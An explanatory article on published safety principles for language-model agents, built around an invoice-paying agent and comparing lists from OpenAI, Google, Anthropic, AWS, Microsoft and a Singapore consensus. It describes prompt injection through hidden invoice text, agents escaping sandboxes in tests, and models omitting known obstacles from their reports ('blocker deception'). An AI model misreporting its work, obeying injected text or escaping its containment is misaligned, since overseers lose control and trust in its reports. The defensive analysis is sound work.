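# Published safety design principles and standards for AI agents built from language models, tools and memory

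## What a scaffolded agent is and what a design principle asks of it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works toward a goal over several steps and acts on other software. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, but an agent can send emails, change files or move money itself. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that chatbots often do harm when somebody acts on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly.

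An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, stores its memory and runs it repeatedly until the task ends. Many developers call this software a harness. Companies and governments now publish design principles for the whole system. A design principle states a property that the system should have, for example that a person can always stop it. What a principle requires in practice depends on how the system's parts fit together and who can change them.

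Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a system in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. Staufer and colleagues set four tests for their index instead of choosing among definitions. An agent must work with little supervision, pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions through at least three tool calls (requests by the model that the scaffold run a program), be able to change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded or unfamiliar tasks.

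One example is an agent that reads a firm's email and pays its invoices, with three tools that let it read mail, search files and pay an account. It passes most of the index's tests easily, though its generality is doubtful because it handles only invoices. Still, 13 of the 30 entries in the index are enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, and paying invoices is a business task where a mistake costs money immediately.

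### One run of the invoice agent

Before any invoice arrives, the agent developer (the company that builds the scaffold) writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the scaffold gives the model at every step. Here the instructions are to pay supplier invoices that match an order on file and to ask the accounts clerk about anything else. The scaffold also holds a short description of each tool and its required inputs, which for the payment tool are an account number, an amount and a reference.

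A clerk asks an agent to pay whatever invoices came in over the weekend. The scaffold joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, any saved notes and the clerk's request into one long text and sends it to the model. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it outputs a tool call, a few lines in a fixed format that name the mail tool and specify messages since Friday. The scaffold reads those lines, checks that the agent may use the tool, runs it and adds the result to the text. In this case, the result is an email from a printing company with an invoice for 1,840 euros.

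The scaffold sends the whole text to the model again, because the model retains nothing between calls. This time the model outputs a request to search the firm's files for the printer's name. The search returns a purchase order for 1,840 euros and a supplier record with a bank account number. That number matches the one on the invoice, so the model outputs a call to the payment tool. A scaffold with an approval gate would stop here until the clerk agreed. Without a gate, the scaffold submits the payment and the bank returns a confirmation. The model then outputs a message to the clerk instead of another tool call, so the scaffold ends the run.

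Anthropic describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the task is finished or the agent needs a person. In many agents, the plan is text that the model writes at one step and receives as input at the next. The path is not fixed in advance. If the two account numbers had differed, the loop could have led to another file search, a question to the clerk or a payment to a thief, depending on what the model produced next.

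Memory is a further complication, because the text grows with every step and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, its context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra, describes how the company's coding agent Codex has handled this limit. When the window filled, Codex replaced earlier work with a summary, and each summary could leave out details such as why a fix had failed. A newer, experimental arrangement lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. For the invoice agent, a summary might leave out the clerk's instruction from Friday to hold all payments to one supplier. The model could then pay that supplier while following every instruction in its context window, because the scaffold had dropped the clerk's instruction.

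If forty invoices arrive at once, the agent may hand them to sub-agents. Each sub-agent is another run of a model, with its own instructions and its own text, that works on one invoice in parallel with the others and returns a short result to the main agent. The clerk no longer has a single thread of actions to follow. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and is still trying out designs to address it. The scaffold also determines whether every sub-agent gets the payment tool, or the sub-agents only check invoices and only the main agent can pay.

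### What a change of scaffold does

The scaffold's effect is clearest when testers hold the model constant. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a test of planning, memory and exploration. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

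The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed an even wider gap. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, although that harness already lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that its harness changes two settings, which it does not name there, to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target the test.

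The model and the harness both contributed substantially to Astra's AGI score, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The model's contribution shows in OpenAI's own comparison, which gives 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score on the standard setup rose by less than 8 points, while changing the setup added about 37 points for the earlier model and about 30 for the later one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, similarly concluded from cyber security benchmarks that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to capability as the model inside it, and that mid-tier models in a good harness can match the results of top-tier ones.

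The second case concerns honesty in reporting, which bears more directly on safety than the results about ability do. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) recounts that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file, out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its published account of the models' tests and risks, calls this "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

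Suppose the invoice agent fails to open the supplier record, takes the account number from the email instead, and tells the clerk only that it has paid. The clerk has no reason to check further. The Codex remedy is part of the Codex scaffold, so a developer who builds an invoice agent on GPT-6.2 Astra cannot assume that it comes with the model. The developer would have to write similar instructions and test whether they work for invoices.

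A published score therefore applies to a model inside a particular scaffold and may not carry over to another. For instance, OpenAI compared the computer-use safety of several companies' models in a generic harness, without the protections that its Codex and ChatGPT Work customers normally get. That is a fair way to compare models, but it gives a less exact idea of what a customer's agent will do.

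### Who controls which layer

Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. The environment is where the agent runs, plus the files, websites and systems it can access. Four parties usually control these layers.

| Party | What it controls | What this settles for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
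| Model developer | Training, and any checks on use of the model | How readily the model questions an unfamiliar account number |
| Agent developer | System prompt, loop, memory, approval gates, sub-agents | Whether a payment goes straight through or waits for the clerk |
| Deployer (here the firm) | Permissions, connected accounts and files, supervision | Which bank account the agent can draw on, and whether it can search payroll files |
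| Tool provider | What a tool accepts and what it reports back | Whether the bank's interface refuses an unknown payee or an amount above a limit |

One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with its models and Codex, but the roles are often separate. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Many agent developers therefore build on a model that they did not train and cannot inspect. They may also replace it quickly. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told OpenAI that it was putting GPT-6 Astra into Devin's harness on launch day. After such a swap, the deployer may see the same buttons and permissions even though a new model is choosing the actions.

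Because control is divided, a safe model does not make a safe agent. Even a model that never misreads an instruction or exceeds its task can make the same payment twice. This happens if the payment tool times out after the bank has accepted the transfer, the tool reports a failure, and the model tries again. The model can also pay a closed account if the deployer has connected an old copy of the supplier list, however carefully it checks the account against that list. An attacker can plant instructions in an email, hoping the model will take them for the clerk's. This is called prompt injection, and the damage depends largely on which tools the agent can use. Anthropic says that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can each leave a well-trained model open to exploitation.

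The model matters no less than the rest of the agent. OpenAI tested two models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, a Codex safeguard that can deny an agent's actions. Auto-review lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 22.0% to 4.3%, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% without Auto-review and 1.8% with it. Changing the model lowered the score more than adding the safeguard did, and the safeguard helped the weaker model more. These figures come from OpenAI's own internal test, and a rate on provoked tasks does not translate into a rate for ordinary work such as handling invoices. They do suggest that neither the better model nor the safeguard makes the other unnecessary. OpenAI also says that its monitoring for misaligned behaviour cannot replace alignment of the model.

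Legal and contractual responsibility does not necessarily follow these lines of control. For example, a firm may be held responsible for a payment that went wrong in software it could not change.

### What a principle asks, and of whom

A design principle applies to the whole system, so more than one party may have to act on it. It is also only one of several instruments that affect an agent's safety, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. The invoice agent example illustrates the differences.

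A design principle is a published statement of a property that the design should have, such as that a person can stop any payment by the invoice agent before the money leaves the firm. A safeguard is a mechanism that puts the principle into effect. For example, the bank's interface could hold each of the agent's payments for an hour so that the clerk can cancel it. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for common use. It might require every agent that pays invoices to have its payments held for at least an hour. Disclosure is what a developer tells outsiders about its system. The maker of the invoice agent might publish the length of the hold and how many cancelled payments still went out in its own tests. An audit is an examination by an independent party, against stated criteria, that ends in a reported conclusion. An outside firm might cancel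 two hundred test payments, find that three went out anyway, and report that the agent fails the requirement.

Any of these can exist without the others. A developer can publish the principle without building the hold, or build an excellent hold without disclosing it. Safeguards for the same principle also differ greatly in strength. The agent developer might use the system prompt to tell the model to wait an hour before each payment. This takes almost no effort, but it works only as long as the model complies. A hold in the bank's interface works whatever the model produces, provided that the agent has no other route to the money. The Codex instructions, like the system prompt, depend on the model's compliance. They substantially reduced unreported obstacles but did not guarantee that every obstacle would be reported.

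Principles for building agents also leave open whether a firm should use one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American security agencies, advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks. Cutting out a low-value process may carry less risk than giving it to an agent. Paying invoices is repetitive, and a firm with twenty regular suppliers might do better with standing orders than with an agent.

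Agent principles also differ from the frameworks in which AI companies set capability thresholds for their models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That framework grades what a model could do in fields where the harm could be severe, and a higher grade calls for stronger safeguards. In the system card passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. The clerk can't learn from those grades whether a payment will wait for approval. A model far below every threshold can still pay a forged invoice. If the payment tool accepts only three payees and small sums, even a model at the highest threshold can do little harm through it.

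The frameworks do affect agents in one way, through the safeguards that come with a grade. OpenAI added safety checks because of GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities, and these checks can interrupt legitimate work. When a task is paused in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the programming interface that other companies use to build their agents, the task stops. An invoice agent could be stopped after the bank has accepted a payment but before the scaffold has recorded it, so the agent developer has to design for this case.

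## The principles developers have published

OpenAI published the earliest of the main lists, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in December 2023, when systems such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. The paper is mainly about accountability. If people agree beforehand on what a prudent developer or user does, they can tell after an accident who fell short. In one example, a user tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the model developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have done the shopping, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer's consent.

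The white paper proposes seven practices for the parties that build and use agents:

1. Evaluate whether the agent suits the task, in conditions as close as possible to real use, because rare errors add up over a long series of actions.
2. Constrain what the agent can do, and require a person's approval for decisions that are too important to get wrong.
3. Give the agent cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money.
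4. Make the agent's activity legible by showing users its reasoning and a ledger of its actions.
5. Monitor the agent automatically with a second AI system.
6. Make actions attributable, for example through a unique identifier that leads back to the person responsible for the agent.
7. Keep the agent interruptible, so that its user can shut it down at any time, along with any sub-agents it has started.

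Shavit and colleagues attached 35 open questions to their list and raised doubts about whether some of the practices would work at all. An agent barred from an action could email somebody and persuade them to take it instead. Malicious text that hijacks an agent could also hijack the monitor that reads it. A user who has to approve many actions quickly may approve them without properly reviewing them. Shavit and colleagues also expected hijacking by attackers to be a significant challenge, but acknowledged that none of the seven practices protects an agent from it.

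### Lists from 2025 and 2026

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, May 2025) names two main risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and offers three principles to address them. First, agents must have well-defined human controllers, so the system has to distinguish its users' instructions from all other text and ask for confirmation before critical or irreversible actions. Second, agents' powers must be limited, and the limits should change with the task. For example, an agent helping with creative writing doesn't need to delete files. Third, agents' actions and planning must be observable, which requires logs of inputs, tool calls and outputs.

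Díaz and colleagues concede that current language models do not rigorously separate instructions from the other text in a prompt. They therefore combine defences that rely on a model's judgment with fixed rules that ordinary software enforces. One rule might block any purchase over $500 and require the user to confirm any purchase between $100 and $500. Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational" in their summary of *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*.

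Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* followed in August 2025 with five principles: keep humans in control while enabling autonomy, make agents' behaviour transparent, align agents with human values and expectations, protect privacy across extended interactions, and secure agents' interactions with other systems. The list is broader than Google's, which deals only with security. One example, under values, involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to organise some files, and the agent, trying to help, deletes what it takes for duplicates and rearranges every folder. In another, under privacy, an agent learns of a confidential decision in one department and mentions it while working for another.

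In April 2026 Anthropic described how it had applied some of these principles. Users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had been tuning out repeated requests for approval, so the company added Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan before the agent starts. Anthropic also trains its models to pause when a task is ambiguous. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This suggests the training has had some effect, though the counts don't measure whether Claude paused at the right moments.

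*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), draws on established security practice. It condenses the company's response to a US standards agency's January 2026 request for information. Two of its principles extend existing practice to agents: secure development should cover every component, and traditional security controls still apply. The other two are more specific to agents. Fixed controls outside the agent should determine which tools and data it can reach, and an agent should gain autonomy as it builds a record of good performance.

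AWS puts more weight on fixed controls than Google does. It calls them the starting point because an attacker's text can override an instruction in a prompt. Google treats fixed rules and model-based defences as two layers that each make up for the other's weaknesses. The difference may narrow, since AWS expects that specialised agents might eventually replace some of the fixed controls.

Microsoft has published several lists of principles at different levels of detail. *Responsible AI for agent design* applies the company's six general AI principles, such as fairness and inclusiveness, to agents. A post on Microsoft's community site gives five principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its current task needs) and human accountability. For Windows, *Experimental Agentic Features* sets three goals: other people should be able to observe an agent's actions and distinguish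 them from the user's, an agent should protect data at least as well as the standards for that data require, and users should approve every request for their data and every action. SecurityWeek reported another principle for Windows, that an agent should never have more permissions than the user who started it.

Microsoft has since built a mechanism for at least one of the Windows goals. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), agent sessions run under their own user accounts, and Windows attributes everything that happens in the agent's container to the agent's identity.

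### The ten principles from Singapore

The most comprehensive list comes from a meeting of researchers, companies and governments that Singapore hosted in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Contributors to the consensus came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in a personal capacity.

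The companion report begins with hazards that security agencies, a Chinese standards committee, an industry security group and academic researchers had already identified. It pairs each hazard with a principle that would reduce it. For example, traceable identity addresses the hazard that nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority. The report uses developers' documentation and published research as evidence of how each principle works in practice, and laws, standards and official guidance to show who already requires or recommends it. Casper and Mindermann counted independent adoption of a principle by several sources as a sign of convergence.

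This method identifies what developers agree on, which is useful for anyone drafting a standard, but it can't show that the principles prevent harm. A list that draws so heavily on existing practice is also unlikely to include a requirement that no developer has yet met.

The companion report draws on Chinese developers as well as American ones. Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents to disable the back key or the functions that end a process, since either could trap the user. Alibaba, Cisco and Okta wrote a framework for authorising agents' operations, including those one agent delegates to another. Tencent Cloud and a Chinese research academy advise deployers to establish a security baseline that includes least privilege before they put an agent to work. ByteDance's AgentArmor treats the record of an agent's run as a program that software can check for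 security problems. These are mostly rules and tools for particular purposes. The commitments major developers made through China's AI industry alliance in February 2026 are closer to the American lists. The developers committed to showing users the full chain of an agent's actions and flagging critical operations.

The table compares the ten principles with four of the company lists. "Supporting tool" means that the company describes a product feature or test that serves the principle's purpose but does not make it part of a principle.

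| Principle and what it requires | Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) | Anthropic | Díaz and colleagues (Google) | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the access that the present task needs | Constrained actions | Tool permissions | Limited powers | Controls outside the agent |
| Traceable identity: a unique, verifiable identity for each agent | Attributability | Absent | Distinct agent identities | Supporting tool |
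| Auditability: records from which others can reconstruct what happened | Ledger of actions | Absent | Logs | Supporting tool |
| Validated deployment: tests and release criteria that match the agent's autonomy | Suitability for the task | Absent | Supporting tool | Earned autonomy |
| Adversarial resilience: the ability to withstand and recover from attacks | Absent, as the paper states | Secure interactions | Separating users' instructions from other text | Adversarial testing |
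| Multi-agent stability: resistance to failures that arise between agents | Discussed outside the seven practices | Attacks through sub-agents only | Absent | Isolation between agents only |
| Runtime assurance: checks that a running agent still behaves as it did when approved | Automatic monitoring | Monitoring for malicious behaviour only | Supporting tool | Monitoring for drift |
| Interruptibility: a person can pause, stop and reverse the agent's actions | Shutdown at any time | Users can stop Claude Code | Users can revoke authority | Absent |
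| Legibility: people can understand why the agent acted | Visible reasoning | Transparency | Observable planning | Supporting tool |
| Human oversight: people decide at defined points | Approval for important decisions | Human control | Confirmation of critical actions | Human decisions on high-consequence actions |

All four companies provide for human oversight and some limit on access. None has a principle that fully covers failures between agents, such as one agent's error spreading through the others. More surprisingly, AWS's four principles do not require that a person be able to switch an agent off, although AWS describes in detail how to contain an agent and when to let it act alone.

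A company's products may include safeguards that its published principles omit. Amazon sells identity management and logging for agents, though neither is among its four principles. Anthropic's 2025 framework has little on failures between agents, but Casper and Mindermann report that the company's Managed Agents service limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate.

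The ten principles have no counterpart to Anthropic's principle on privacy, although isolating sessions and restricting access would protect some private data. They also leave out alignment with human values. Casper and Mindermann explain that their list addresses agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. It doesn't cover an agent that works as its engineers built it but pursues the wrong goal effectively.

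Casper and Mindermann warn that the ten listed principles are not equally ready for use, and they call their findings exploratory. Least privilege, traceable identity and auditability come largely from established security engineering, so developers can draw on existing tools. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles, and the companion report describes much of the work on it as unfinished research. Legibility is more mature in law than in engineering. Governments have long asked for explanations of automated decisions, but research by Anthropic suggests that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the reasoning behind its output. The maker of the invoice agent could quickly restrict its file access, but would have much more trouble proving that the agent's stated reason for a payment was the real one.

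### Whether any real design would break them

To test how much a principle restricts developers, one can look for an agent that someone might plausibly build that would violate it. If there is no such agent, a developer can adopt the principle without changing anything.

Google's "Agent powers must have limitations" fails this test as a heading. Even an agent with administrator rights on every computer in a firm has limits, such as being unable to open a physical safe. A writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog, which covers software security, responded to the heading with mock gratitude. The text under the heading is considerably better because it requires that agents cannot extend their own privileges beyond what someone has authorised in advance. An invoice agent that could give itself access to the payroll files would violate this requirement. The software developer Simon Willison viewed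 the principle more favourably, and called its idea of permissions that change with the task more sophisticated than earlier approaches.

The other lists are equally uneven. No design could violate AWS's statement that traditional security controls remain fully applicable. AWS's principle calling for controls outside the agent is much stronger. The invoice agent violates it if the only limit on payments is a sentence in the system prompt.

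Anthropic writes that humans should retain control over how agents pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. It does not specify which decisions count as high-stakes, and it says only that it aims to adhere to its principles. The most specific statement in its framework describes Claude Code, which by default may read files in its working directory but must ask before it changes code or systems. Users can check this in a few minutes. However, the statement covers only one product in its default setting, and users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks.

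Casper and Mindermann define least privilege as restricting an agent to the minimum necessary for its current task. Giving an agent that pays suppliers access to payroll files clearly violates this. Giving it access to three years of old invoices is harder to judge, because it might need them to spot a duplicate, and somebody has to decide what "necessary" means.

A principle can also be too strict. Microsoft's goal is for users to approve all requests for their data and all actions, so a single unapproved file search would violate it. Taken literally, it would make the clerk approve every search and every payment for forty invoices. AWS warns that people who must approve every action begin to do so by reflex, and Anthropic saw Claude Code's users stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts. The clerk could therefore approve a forged invoice without reading it, and the agent would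 still meet Microsoft's goal.

### Rewriting a vague principle

In a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues offer a more precise principle for shutdown. They suggest that companies running agents could have to ensure that a user can always activate a graceful shutdown, and that an agent should not be able to halt or tamper with the attempt. A tester can check this by starting the agent, pressing stop at many different moments, including halfway through a payment, and seeing whether it ever continues. A single failure would break the principle. However, the wording sets no time limit for stopping, and "graceful" could mean several things when the agent has already sent two of five meeting invitations. Shavit and colleagues also allow that shutdown may be the wrong priority when an agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

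Google's heading about limited powers can be made as easy to test. For the invoice agent, it might read:

The bank's interface blocks any payment by the agent that exceeds 2,000 euros or would take the day's total above 10,000 euros, whatever the model outputs. Neither the agent nor its sub-agents can raise these limits. The developer publishes both limits and gives outside testers an account with dummy money.

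An outside tester can now look for a breach. The printing company's invoice for 1,840 euros should go through, and a payment of 2,001 euros should fail. If the tester submits six invoices for 1,900 euros in one day, the bank should pay five and refuse the sixth. The tester can then give the invoices to several sub-agents at once, or send an email with a hidden instruction to raise the limit, and check that the result is the same.

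Without the daily total, a thief could divide a large sum into small payments and never break the principle. Precise wording lets people spot such gaps before anybody loses money. The test account lets outsiders check the agent themselves. If the developer kept all testing in-house, they would probably learn of a violation only after a real loss.

### The case for broad wording

The strongest reason for developers to write broad principles is that designs change quickly. If the industry had agreed in 2024 that a person must approve each action before an agent takes it, the rule would have been easy to test, but it would have ruled out Plan Mode, which Anthropic introduced because approving actions one at a time was working badly. OpenAI's white paper likewise avoided recommending ways to train models because training practices were changing too fast.

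Anthropic says that the right balance between autonomy and oversight varies dramatically between situations, and it wants its framework to offer adaptable guidance. A limit of 2,000 euros would stop a car dealer's agent from doing its job and would be far too high for an agent that orders groceries. Díaz and colleagues point out that an agent that sends an email after reading a document may be doing exactly what the user wants or may be helping an attacker steal the document, and that a simple rule cannot distinguish the two.

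A precise principle can also create false confidence. A forged invoice for 1,840 euros passes both payment limits above, so an agent could pay several such invoices in a year and its developer could still truthfully report that it had never broken the principle.

Most of these objections apply to putting particular numbers and methods into a general principle. They are weaker against a general principle with more specific, dated requirements beneath it, which is roughly how Microsoft organises its internal rules. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company's AI principles have stayed in place through successive kinds of AI. The Responsible AI Standard, which puts those principles into effect, dates from 2019. Microsoft updated it in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, issued further guidance in 2024 and 2025, and has now rebuilt it. Microsoft's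 *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the new version combines core requirements that always apply with requirements for particular scenarios, which can change as capabilities and risks do. Agentic AI is one of those scenarios. If a company can revise detailed requirements this often for its own engineers, rapid change is not a good reason to publish only broad principles.

A similar approach can handle differences in context. A general principle could require deployers to set a maximum for every tool that changes something outside the conversation. Software outside the model would enforce the maximum, and no agent could raise it. The car dealer and the grocery shopper would choose different maximums, and an outsider could test both agents. False confidence would still be a danger, because neither this principle nor a vaguer one would have caught the forged invoice. Catching it would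 take further principles, such as a check on who receives the money.

Some companies already offer tools for making principles more specific. Microsoft has released ASSERT, an open-source framework that customers can use to turn their written policies for an agent into repeatable tests. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* rewrites the company's principles as questions, such as whether an agent keeps a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs. Such a question is easier to check than a general call for observability. But developers answer the questions themselves, and Google neither collects nor shares the answers, so a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

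Alignment with human values is the hardest of the published principles to make precise. A tester can count payments above a limit but has no comparable way to measure whether an agent understood what its user wanted. Anthropic says that reliable measures of agents' value alignment are difficult to build, and that its principles on transparency and control will be particularly important until such measures exist. In April 2026 it wrote that the field had no rigorous, standardised comparison even for the narrower question of how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty. Companies test their own agents by their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results.

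## Limiting what an agent can reach and whom it obeys

Least privilege restricts an agent to the access its current task needs, so that access should end when the task does. The principle is among the easiest published ones to test, because an outsider can have the agent request a forbidden file or payment and see whether the request fails. Firms have long applied least privilege to employees and ordinary software, whose duties change slowly enough that an administrator can grant rights once and review them occasionally. But an agent may pay an invoice and search for a lost contract five minutes later, and nobody can list in advance every tool call its model will output.

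Some permissions are therefore fixed at setup and hold for every run, while others change with the task. The deployer or agent developer chooses the fixed ones. The scaffold, or a separate permission service, grants the others when a task begins and withdraws them when it ends. For the invoice agent, the two might look like this:

| What the agent reaches | Fixed at setup | Granted for one task |
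|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read the invoices mailbox, never send | Messages since Friday |
| Files | Orders and supplier records, never payroll | The printing company's order and record |
| Payments | Listed suppliers only, up to 2,000 euros each time and 10,000 a day | One payment of 1,840 euros to the printing company |

Fixed permissions are simpler to write and test, but they have to cover every task the agent will ever do, so the agent has more access than its current task needs. Task permissions reduce the excess access, but something has to decide what each task needs. If the model decides after reading an email, the email's author can influence the decision. It is safer for the scaffold to derive task permissions from sources that a stranger cannot write to. In the table, the right to pay 1,840 euros comes from the firm's own purchase order, and the invoice only prompts the search for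 that order.

An agent's access also has to be tied to a person's authority. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. A bank's interface, for example, receives the same credential whether a clerk asked the agent to make a payment or a stranger's email prompted the agent to make it.

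### Why prompt injection makes access limits necessary

When a clerk asks an agent to process an invoice emailed by a stranger, the model receives the request and the invoice as one text. An attacker can therefore add a line to the invoice, in white letters on a white background, that tells the agent to pay a different account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

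Developers can train a model to ignore such text, or put a filter in front of it that looks for attacks. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accept that both defences make attacks harder. An attacker facing a filter built on a second model, for example, has to deceive two models instead of one. But they note that neither defence guarantees protection, and compare the problem to computer vision, where over a decade of research on images altered to fool a classifier has not produced a full solution.

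A low failure rate is not much comfort when attackers can keep trying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the invoice agent receives 500 hostile messages in a year, that each has a 1% chance of hijacking it, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 500 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or about 99.3%.

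On the same assumptions, 69 messages give the attacker a 50% chance of hijacking the model. If the model's failure rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, the attacker's chance with 500 messages would fall to about 5%. Sending 50,000 messages would bring it back to 99.3%.

Real attempts are not independent. If all 500 messages were copies of one email that either always works or never does, the chance of a success could be as low as 1%. But an attacker who learns from each failure would have a higher chance of success than the formula predicts. The calculation still shows why a firm shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone when a single success is expensive.

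Access limits reduce what an attacker gains by hijacking an agent, though the agent remains as easy to fool. If the firm's account holds 300,000 euros, one hijacked run could empty it without limits. With the fixed permissions in the table, a hijacked run can send at most 10,000 euros in a day, and only to suppliers the firm already pays, so a thief who isn't one of them gets nothing.

### From tool lists to separate hardware

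The simplest safeguard is a tool allowlist, a list of the only tools that the scaffold will run for the agent. For the invoice agent, a list of tool names alone does little, because an agent that can call "pay" with any account number can send money to any account. The list also has to restrict the inputs to each tool.

Tools that seem harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only search for files and move them. Hostile text could still cause it to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Even fetching a web page can leak data if the agent puts a secret into the address it requests. For this reason, Meta suggests that a travel assistant should visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it constructed itself.

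A credential is the password, key or token with which software proves its right to use a system. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, and the system that issues it can also tie it to one task. The invoice agent might receive a token that works for ten minutes and for one payment to the printing company. A token stolen the next day would be useless. But expiry does not stop an attacker who hijacks the agent while the token is valid, because the attacker can have the agent use it.

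An agent is safer still if it never holds the credential. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security products, describes an open-source NVIDIA program that runs each agent in its own sandbox, under a written policy that covers files, system calls, outgoing network traffic and credentials. The agent never sees the real credentials, so an attacker can't use a hostile email to trick it into revealing them. OpenShell also logs every decision to allow or deny an action.

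A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. If the invoice agent opens a spreadsheet containing malicious code, the code can damage the sandbox but should not reach the firm's other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox for an agent that answers questions about a database by writing and running code, and they judge that it does not make the agent less useful. But the agent's answers still leave the sandbox, and they may contain data that the person asking should not see.

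Sandboxes need some connection to the outside, so all outgoing traffic passes through a network gateway that lets it continue only to approved destinations. For the invoice agent, these might be the mail server, the bank and the company that runs the model. The gateway would block an upload to a thief's server but not a payment to the thief's account, because that request goes to the bank.

All these safeguards are weaker if they run where the agent runs. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, as some have during developers' own tests, might be able to switch off a gateway on the same machine. NVIDIA (2026) cites such escapes as a reason for its Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design published in September 2026. One of its two layers, OpenShell, runs the sandbox and applies the policy on the server's main processor. The other, Sentry, monitors the agent and enforces policy from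 a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles the server's network traffic.

In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD systems, the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. An agent must call the model at every step of its loop, so whoever controls that path can halt the agent. An agent that took over the server's operating system would still have to send its next request through hardware it did not control.

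An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page lists five principles behind the platform: verifiable policy, enforcement outside the agent's environment, control of the path to the model, more authority for agents whose reasoning is more visible, and responsibility shared among AI labs, hardware makers and the businesses that use agents. The fourth principle is the most doubtful, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading.

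Separate hardware protects the enforcement of a policy, but someone still has to write a good policy. If the policy permits payments to any account, Sentry would allow a transfer to a thief. The design also requires particular NVIDIA hardware, so a small firm that rents its invoice agent over the internet would depend on its provider to install it.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 involved an internal AI tool. It may become an important case for least privilege, but the published findings do not yet establish this.

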